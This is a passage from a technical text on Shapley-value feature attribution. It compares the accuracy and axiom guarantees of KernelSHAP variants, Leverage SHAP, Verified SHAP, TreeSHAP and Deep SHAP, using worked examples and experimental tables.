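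This works for any v without interactions among more than two features, as long as the sample determines a unique fit. For such a v, the exact scores miss the values of S and its complement by the same amount e. If we change the scores but keep their total, the fitted value of S moves by d and that of its complement by −d. The pair's squared error goes from 2e² to 2e² + 2d², so any change makes the fit worse.

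Pairing each coalition with its complement is not enough to make KernelSHAP's scores exact when three features interact. Take four features, with v = 1 if features 1, 2 and 3 are all known and 0 otherwise. The exact scores are 1/3 for each of these three features and 0 for feature 4. With all eight coalitions of one or three features, which form four complete pairs, KernelSHAP gives 0.375 to each of the first three features and −0.125 to the null feature. The scores become exact only when we add the six remaining coalitions, which contain two features each.

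If v is additive, so that each feature contributes the same amount to every coalition, even unpaired KernelSHAP is exact. *Shapley Values* (2025) states that this requires only enough different coalitions to determine a unique fit. It also proves that the errors approach a normal distribution as the sample grows, which justifies approximate confidence intervals.

Covert and Lee also proposed an unbiased version of KernelSHAP, whose estimates equal the Shapley values on average. It multiplies each sampled v(S) by its coefficient in the Shapley formula, divided by the probability of drawing S, rather than fitting a regression. For the game with v({1, 2}) = v({1, 2, 3}) = 1, let q be the share of draws that land on {1, 2}. The estimates are then 1/3 + q for features 1 and 2, and 1/3 − 2q for feature 3. They always sum to 1, and they are exact when q equals its average value, 1/6. With six draws,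 this happens only about 40% of the time, and otherwise feature 3, the null feature, gets a non-zero score.

The sum stays correct because the coefficients of v(S) across the M Shapley formulas add up to zero for every S except the empty and full coalitions. In a three-player game, for example, v({1}) has coefficient 1/3 in player 1's formula and −1/6 in each of the other two. An error in estimating v({1}) therefore moves credit between the features without changing the total.

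### Approximately fair scores

If estimates cannot satisfy an axiom exactly, one can ask how badly they violate it and how often. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, give each feature a tolerance

e_i = ε_1 |φ_i| + ε_2

where φ_i is the exact score, ε_1 sets the relative error and ε_2 the absolute error. They call the estimates (ε_1, ε_2, δ)-Shapley fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of the following hold at once:

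- if feature i's exact score is zero, its estimate is within ε_2 of zero;
- if two features have equal exact scores, their estimates differ by at most e_i + e_j;
- if adding i always gives at least as high a value as adding j, and sometimes a higher one, then i's estimate is not below j's by e_i + e_j or more.

Exact Shapley values satisfy this definition with all three parameters equal to zero. Estimates satisfy it whenever each one is within e_i of its exact score, so accuracy alone is enough.

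Zhou and colleagues leave local accuracy off the list because they consider it unsuitable for machine learning and hard to verify. This is more convincing for their main application, pricing training data, than for SHAP, where a user can check an explanation by comparing the sum of its scores with f(x) minus the base value. They also leave out consistency, because the definition concerns a single v.

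To find out how many samples are enough, they define a fidelity score for each unbiased estimate:

fidelity = ( |φ_i| + ε_2/ε_1 )² / variance of the estimate

Estimates that share orders are fair with δ = M/(ε_1² F), where F is the lowest fidelity score of any feature. This follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large error using only the variance.

This bound is conservative for the sickness score. The fever contributes 5 or −3, so its estimate from m orders has variance 16/m. For ε_1 = 0.1, ε_2 close to zero and δ = 0.05, the bound requires F = 4,000, or about 64,000 orders, while a normal approximation requires about 6,100. Running one order forwards and backwards gives the exact scores.

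Zhou and colleagues describe the necessary budget as linear in the number of players M if the estimates are independent, and quadratic if they are not. In fact it is quadratic in both cases. Their formula for independent estimates is proportional to

M / [ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M) ]

and the bracket shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M. For δ = 0.05, going from 10 to 100 players multiplies the result by about 100.

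The greedy active estimation algorithm gives each new sample to the player with the lowest fidelity score. It also estimates which positions in an ordering give a player the largest contributions, and samples those positions more often. A larger α keeps this sampling closer to uniform. Each player has its own samples, so the estimated Shapley values may not add up to the total that local accuracy requires.

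In their first experiments, Zhou and colleagues duplicated 50 training examples and estimated the value of all 100 copies. Identical examples often received clearly different values, but this happened less often with the researchers' own algorithm than with existing methods. They also measured the total error on examples with almost no effect, on a scale where all the values sum to 1. The error was 0.014 for the best setting of their algorithm, 0.021 for ordinary sampled orders, and 0.64 for unbiased KernelSHAP.

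The feature attribution experiment used a random forest on a wine data set with seven features. The last column counts how often the estimates rank two features in the opposite order from the exact values, with each pair counted twice.

| Method | Average relative error | Reversed rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy active estimation, α = 5 | 3.1% | 0 |
| Greedy active estimation, α = 0 | 6.4% | 0.8 |
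| Sampled orders | 4.4% | 0.4 |
| Sampling stratified by coalition size | 6.7% | 0 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 15% | 3.6 |

The algorithm beats ordinary sampling only with a suitable α. The test is also odd for estimators, because seven features have just 128 coalitions and each method computed 1,300 marginal contributions. Evaluating every coalition would have required less computation and given exact results. The KernelSHAP results do not apply to the standard version, because Zhou and colleagues used the unbiased one. They believed it to be more efficient, but Musco and Witter report that Covert and Lee found it less accurate than the original.

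### Error bounds for regression estimates

For years nobody had proved how many coalitions KernelSHAP needs for a given accuracy. Musco and Witter proved a bound for a modified version, Leverage SHAP, which draws coalitions according to their leverage scores. A leverage score measures how much influence one data point can have on a regression. A coalition of k out of M features has a score of 1/C(M, k), so every size from 1 to M − 1 has the same total probability. With 100 features, about 20% of KernelSHAP's draws are coalitions of one or 99 features, compared with 2% of Leverage SHAP's.

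For a fixed accuracy and failure probability, the number of coalitions that Leverage SHAP needs grows only in proportion to M log M. With high probability, the estimates φ̂ then satisfy

Σ (φ̂_i − φ_i)² ≤ ε γ Σ φ_i²

where ε is the chosen accuracy and γ measures how far v is from additive. For an additive v, γ is 0. It is 3 for the three-feature game in which v({1, 2}) = v({1, 2, 3}) = 1.

The bound limits the total error, so it gives only weak versions of the lost properties. If εγ is 0.01 and the exact scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the bound guarantees that the null feature's estimate is within about 0.07 of zero and that the other two estimates differ by at most 0.1. An error of this size can easily change the sign of a small score. Musco and Witter note that guaranteeing a small relative error is NP-hard.

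The method was tested on tree models, for which exact scores are available. The table shows the median of the total squared error divided by Σ φ_i², with ten coalitions per feature. The SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP uses paired sampling and avoids drawing the same coalition twice.

| Data set | Features | Plain KernelSHAP | SHAP library's KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 0.018 | 0.0021 | 0.0001 |
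| Diabetes | 10 | 0.024 | 0.0037 | 0.0010 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.088 | 0.016 | 0.0092 |

Most of the improvement over plain KernelSHAP on the Communities dataset comes from techniques the library already uses. Pairing alone reduced Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of about four or more. Leverage SHAP is also available in the shapiq library.

Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, then proved the first such bounds for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are at most a logarithmic factor worse than leverage scores in the worst case, and much better for some models. No sampling scheme was best in all their experiments.

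Their bounds also help explain why the regression is usually more accurate than the unbiased version. The regression's error depends on the part of v that an additive model cannot fit, while the unbiased version's error depends on all of v. If v is additive, the part that cannot be fitted is zero, but the unbiased version can still be wrong.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends this explanation to many other estimators. Each behaves as if it computed the exact scores of a simple stand-in for v and then used sampling to correct the difference. KernelSHAP's stand-in is an additive function, and the unbiased version's stand-in is zero. The closer the stand-in is to v, the less sampling has to correct. The paper's method, EASE, fits a stand-in to a first batch of coalitions and uses it to choose the next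 batch. EASE had lower errors than existing estimators for the same number of evaluations. The theory applies once the number of sampled coalitions is somewhat larger than the number of players.

The bounds for Leverage SHAP and KernelSHAP grow in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the probability of failure, so reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% can require 50 times as many coalitions. *Adalina* (2026) proves a bound for a modified unbiased KernelSHAP that grows only with log(1/δ), so the same reduction requires 2.3 times as many. It does this by bounding the error of all the scores together instead of one at a time.

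These results describe how the required computation grows, but they do not give a margin of error for a particular explanation. They contain unspecified constants, and quantities such as γ depend on the values of all the coalitions, including those outside the sample.

### Guaranteed bounds for one network

Verified SHAP, an algorithm by Boetius and colleagues, does give such a margin. It needs access to the network's weights, but its lower and upper bounds on each score are guaranteed to hold.

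The algorithm treats the presence of each undecided feature as a number anywhere between 0 and 1, and passes this range through the network layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes max(0, 2a − 3b) and both a and b lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − 3b lies between −3 and 2, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 2. Boetius and colleagues use a more precise version that tracks linear functions instead of plain ranges. The last layer gives limits on v for a group of coalitions at once.

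Take a network that outputs max(0, z_1 + z_2 − 1), where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is missing, and which ignores feature 3. This is again the game with v({1, 2}) = v({1, 2, 3}) = 1. Over all four coalitions that feature 1 can join, its contribution lies between 0 and 1, and so does its score. Splitting the coalitions by whether they include feature 2 settles the matter. Without feature 2 the contribution is always 0, and with it the contribution is always 1. The total Shapley weight of a group is

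1 / [ (s + 1) × C(s, r) ]

if the group fixes s features, r of them as present. Here s is 1, so both groups have weight 1/2 and the score is exactly 1/2. The algorithm never has to decide whether feature 3 is present.

The lower and upper limits on each feature's score can answer some questions before they meet. If both limits for a feature are above zero, its score is positive and it cannot be a null feature. If the lower limit for one feature is above the upper limit for another, their ranking is certain. The exact scores must satisfy local accuracy, though the midpoints of the limits may not, and this requirement can narrow the limits further. Suppose that three scores sum to 1, the first lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second lies between 0.3 and 0.4. The third must then lie between 0 and 0.3, even if the algorithm's limits for it are still −0.5 and 0.5.

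The limits are more useful when they are narrow. The algorithm reached a margin of 10% of the network's output. Many of the 60 scores in the Sonar data set may well be smaller than that, and their signs would then remain unknown.

A single run of KernelSHAP is much faster than Verified SHAP but gives no indication of its error. Boetius and colleagues therefore repeated KernelSHAP 100 times with the largest samples that fitted into memory:

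| Data set | KernelSHAP, 100 runs | Verified SHAP, exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 346 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Default | 123 seconds | 133 seconds |
| Auto | 351 seconds | 316 seconds |

Even with these samples, KernelSHAP was less accurate than Verified SHAP. For a rough explanation of one prediction, a single run of KernelSHAP still takes less computation.

Exact scores for neural networks also let researchers test estimators on models other than trees. Boetius and colleagues found that Leverage SHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP on three data sets, in line with Musco and Witter's results. TreeMSR, which approximates v with a tree model, had done well in earlier tests on tree models, but its accuracy on neural networks varied widely between data sets.

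In the timing tests, the limits do not account for the error from using 100 background rows to represent a population.

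## Shortcuts for trees and neural networks

KernelSHAP and the sampling methods need only the model's outputs. TreeSHAP and Deep SHAP also use the model's internal structure, which makes them much faster. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values, but one of its two versions uses a value function that depends on how the tree is built. Deep SHAP's scores add up to the correct total but can differ from the Shapley values, even when the model is just a product of three inputs.

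### One pass through a tree

Lundberg and colleagues introduced TreeSHAP in 2018. They start from a slow method that walks through the tree once per coalition. If a node splits on a feature in the coalition, the method follows the branch that x takes; otherwise, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way.

TreeSHAP replaces these walks with a single one by working out what each leaf adds to all the coalitions. Take a leaf with output w. For each feature j on the path to this leaf, let o_j be 1 if x passes the path's tests of j, and 0 otherwise. Let z_j be the share of training rows that took the path's branch at the test of j, or the product of these shares if the path tests j more than once. When only the features in S are known, the leaf adds to v(S) the amount

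w × (product of o_j over path features in S) × (product of z_j over path features not in S)

The Shapley weights depend on coalition size, so the algorithm needs the total of these products for each size. Finding the totals amounts to multiplying out

(z_1 + o_1t)(z_2 + o_2t) … (z_d + o_dt)

for the d features on the path. The coefficient of t^k is the total for all coalitions that contain k of them. Each new feature on the way down adds one factor. At the leaf, the algorithm divides out the factor of feature i, which leaves the totals a_0, …, a_(d−1) for the coalitions that i could join. The leaf then adds to i's score

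w (o_i − z_i) × Σ [ k! (d − k − 1)! / d! ] a_k

With ten features on the path, 11 coefficients replace 1,024 coalitions. Features that do not appear on the path are null features for this leaf, so leaving them out does not change the other features' scores.

Model B from the fever and cough example outputs 90 for both symptoms, 10 for a cough alone and 0 otherwise, and each branch takes half the rows. For a patient with both symptoms, only two leaves matter:

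| Leaf | Output | Cough gets | Fever gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 90 | 90 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 33.75 | 90 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 33.75 |
| Cough alone | 10 | 10 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1.25 | 10 × (−1/2) × 3/4 = −3.75 |
| Total | | 35 | 30 |

Tree SHAP's running time per tree grows with the number of leaves times the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every added feature. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

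### Using a background sample

The second version of TreeSHAP compares x with one background row at a time. The share z_j is then 1 if the background row passes the path's tests of j, and 0 if it does not. If neither x nor the row passes the tests of some feature, no mixture of the two reaches the leaf. Otherwise, as the documentation of shapiq describes, the algorithm sorts the features into those that must come from x and those that must come from the background row. Let there be e of the former and r of the latter. A coalition reaches the leaf if it contains all e features and none of the r, so the leaf gives

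- w × (e − 1)! r! / (e + r)! to each feature that must come from x
- −w × e! (r − 1)! / (e + r)! to each feature that must come from the background row

For the sickness score, with a symptom-free row as the background, the leaf for both symptoms has output 2 and contributes 1 to each symptom. The leaf for a fever alone has output 5, so it contributes 2.5 to the fever and −2.5 to the cough. The leaf for a cough alone contributes −2.5 to the fever and 2.5 to the cough. The contributions to each symptom sum to 1, which is its Shapley value.

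Averaging over the background rows gives marginal SHAP values that are exact for that sample and satisfy local accuracy, consistency and symmetry. The running time is proportional to the number of background rows, and SHAP's documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000 of them.

Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, the SHAP library has by default used this version if the user supplies background data, and the training counts if not. Omitting the optional background data can therefore change the value function.

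### What the training counts leave out

Lundberg and colleagues intended the version with training counts to compute conditional SHAP. Van den Broeck and colleagues, who write that the problem was noticed in discussions on GitHub, show that it does not. Their data set has six rows with two binary features: (0, 0) twice, (0, 1) once, (1, 0) once and (1, 1) twice. The tree tests x_1 first and then x_2.

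Suppose we know only that x_2 = 0. Three rows match, two with x_1 = 0 and one with x_1 = 1, so the correct conditional average is 2/3 × f(0, 0) + 1/3 × f(1, 0). TreeSHAP instead gives both outputs a weight of 1/2, because it weights the two branches at the test of x_1 by their counts over all six rows, not just the three with x_2 = 0.

If the tree outputs 6 for (0, 0) and 0 for everything else, the average output is 2, so the scores for (0, 0) must sum to 4. The two features play the same role in both the function and the data, so conditional and marginal SHAP give each of them 2. But TreeSHAP with training counts gives 2.5 to x_1 and 1.5 to x_2. If the tree tests x_2 first, these scores are swapped.

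More training data does not help. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* proves this with two trees that compute the same function of two features between −1 and 1. The output is 2.03 if x_2 is negative. If x_2 is positive, it is 1 for negative x_1 and 2 for positive x_1. The data are distributed as follows:

| | x_1 negative | x_1 positive |
|---|---|---|
| x_2 positive | 27% | 39% |
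| x_2 negative | 33% | 1% |

For an input with negative x_1 and positive x_2, the output is 1 and the base value is about 1.740. The conditional row below assumes that the features depend on each other only through their signs.

| Method | v(x_1 known) | v(x_2 known) | x_1 gets | x_2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training counts, x_2 tested first | 1.350 | 1.591 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Training counts, x_1 tested first | 1.567 | 1.400 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
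| Marginal SHAP, either tree | 1.350 | 1.400 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional SHAP, either tree | 1.567 | 1.591 | −0.382 | −0.358 |

Each tree takes one value from conditional SHAP and the other from marginal SHAP. It conditions correctly on the root feature, because the counts below the root cover only the matching rows, but it treats the other feature as independent. The feature ranking reverses between the two trees for 27% of inputs. Their first splits leave almost the same variance, 0.160 and 0.158, so a training algorithm could plausibly produce either tree.

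### Consistency with correlated features

The version that uses training counts computes exact Shapley values, so it satisfies local accuracy, consistency and symmetry for the value function that the counts define. But that function depends on the order in which the tree tests features, so consistency is a weak guarantee. The problem does not appear in the original fever and cough example because its symptoms are independent.

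Suppose instead that 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, and 10% have each symptom alone. The two trees stay the same: Model A tests fever first, and Model B, which adds 10 for a cough, tests cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, the scores are:

| Method | Fever in A | Cough in A | Fever in B | Cough in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 24 | 24 | 24 | 29 |
| Conditional SHAP | 24 | 24 | 25.5 | 27.5 |
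| Training counts | 36 | 12 | 12 | 41 |

With training counts, the fever's score falls by two thirds, although none of its marginal contributions decreases under either the marginal or the conditional value function. Lundberg and colleagues criticised the Saabas method for the same kind of failure.

Training counts are enough for marginal SHAP if every node on the same level of the tree applies the same test, as in models from the CatBoost library. In the example with two trees, the one that tests x_1 first has this form. Its four leaves contain 27%, 39%, 33% and 1% of the rows, so one can work out that x_1 is negative in 60% of them. The other tree never tests x_1 when x_2 is negative, so one cannot work out this figure from its counts.

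*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* presents an algorithm that computes exact marginal SHAP values using the whole training set as background data. It computes the scores for every leaf once and stores them in tables, so explaining a new prediction only requires looking them up. The sampling error is usually smaller than with a background sample, because the training set has many more rows.

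### Passing scores back through a network

Deep SHAP extends DeepLIFT, which compares x with a single reference input. Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper on series of models describes how it works backwards through a network. At the last layer, a rule divides the change in the output among the layer's inputs. Each input's share divided by the change in that input is its multiplier, the credit per unit of change. The layer before uses these multipliers to divide the credit among its own inputs, and so on back to the features.

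For a weighted sum, each input's share is its weight times its change. For a function of one input, such as max(0, a), the multiplier is the slope given by DeepLIFT's rescale rule. When a network multiplies two changing inputs, an older copy of SHAP's *deep_tf.py*, the library's code for TensorFlow networks, applies the Shapley formula with the two inputs as players.

Take x_1x_2x_3 at (1, 1, 1) with a reference of zeros. A network can compute it as (x_1x_2)x_3. In the last multiplication, x_1x_2 and x_3 both rise from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/2. The change in x_1x_2 is 1, which makes its multiplier 1/2. In the first multiplication, x_1 and x_2 each account for 1/2 of that change, so each gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Grouping the product differently changes the scores:

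| Method | x_1 gets | x_2 gets | x_3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP, (x_1x_2)x_3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Deep SHAP, x_1(x_2x_3) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first row treats x_1x_2 as a single player until the last step. In this example, that is the same as averaging over only the four orders in which x_1 and x_2 enter consecutively. Python multiplies from left to right, so a programmer who writes the product in the usual order gets the first row without deliberately choosing it.

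Symmetry fails because the three features are interchangeable but don't all get the same score. Consistency fails too, because x_1 has the same marginal contributions in both rows but gets different scores.

Networks without multiplications between features have the same problem. With inputs of 0 or 1, the units max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1) and max(0, 2x_1 + x_2 − 2) both output 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1) with a reference of zeros, each feature therefore has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both units. Deep SHAP gives these values for the first unit, but for the second it gives 2/3 to x_1 and 1/3 to x_2, in proportion to their weights.

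Local accuracy does hold, as in DeepLIFT, and averaging over many references extends it to a background sample. According to Chen and colleagues, an earlier version used the average input as its only reference, which is wrong for nonlinear models. If the model is x² and the background rows are −1 and 1, the average input is 0 but the average output is 1. For x = 3, the earlier version gives a score of 9 − 0 = 9, and averaging over both rows gives the correct score of 9 − 1 = 8.

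The backward pass also works when different organisations own parts of a model. If a bank's loan model uses a credit score from another company, the bank can calculate how much the score contributed to its prediction, and the company can divide that contribution among the score's inputs, without either having to share its model.

| Method | Value function | Local accuracy | Consistency | Symmetry |
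|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP with a background sample | Marginal, for the sample | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| TreeSHAP with training counts | Defined by the counts | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| TreeSHAP with training counts | Marginal or conditional, for the training data | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| Deep SHAP | Marginal, for the sample | Holds if every operation has a suitable rule | Can fail | Can fail |

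### The additivity check

By default, the SHAP library runs an additivity check, which tests whether the scores from TreeSHAP and Deep SHAP satisfy local accuracy.

For tree models, the SHAP library checks that the scores and the base value add up to the model's output. According to the documentation, this check takes little time but runs only for explanations of the model's margin (its raw output before any conversion to a probability), not for explanations of probabilities or of the model's loss. Users who check the sum themselves can get a false alarm if they compare it with a predicted probability, because the raw output of an XGBoost classifier is in log-odds. If the base value is −1 and the scores sum to 2, the log-odds are 1, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.73.

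For neural networks, SHAP's documentation describes the scores as approximations that sum to the output minus its average over the background sample. The older TensorFlow code stops with an error if the sum and this difference are 0.01 or more apart for any prediction. According to the error message, the cause may be rounding or an operation that the software does not fully support. Because the limit does not change with the scale of the output, it can be too strict for a model that predicts house prices and too lenient for one that predicts very small probabilities.

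An unsupported operation can produce a large gap between the scores and the actual change in output. For operations without a special rule, such as the square root, the older code uses the ordinary slope at the reference input. Between a reference of 1 and an input of 9, the square root rises by 2. Its slope at 1 is 1/2, so the input gets a score of 1/2 × 8 = 4, which is 2 too high, and the check fails.

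Developers have since added support for more operations, and SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list two types of PyTorch layer, Identity and Flatten, added in June and October 2025. The notes also record two fixes to the check itself in March 2025, one for an integer overflow that caused false failures and one for tolerances that were too tight. In May 2026 the developers corrected an actual error in the totals that the graphics-card version of TreeSHAP gave for some multiclass XGBoost models.

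The check cannot detect scores that add up to the correct total but divide it wrongly among the features. For example, the scores 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 for x_1x_2x_3 pass the check, as do the conflicting scores from two trees that compute the same function.
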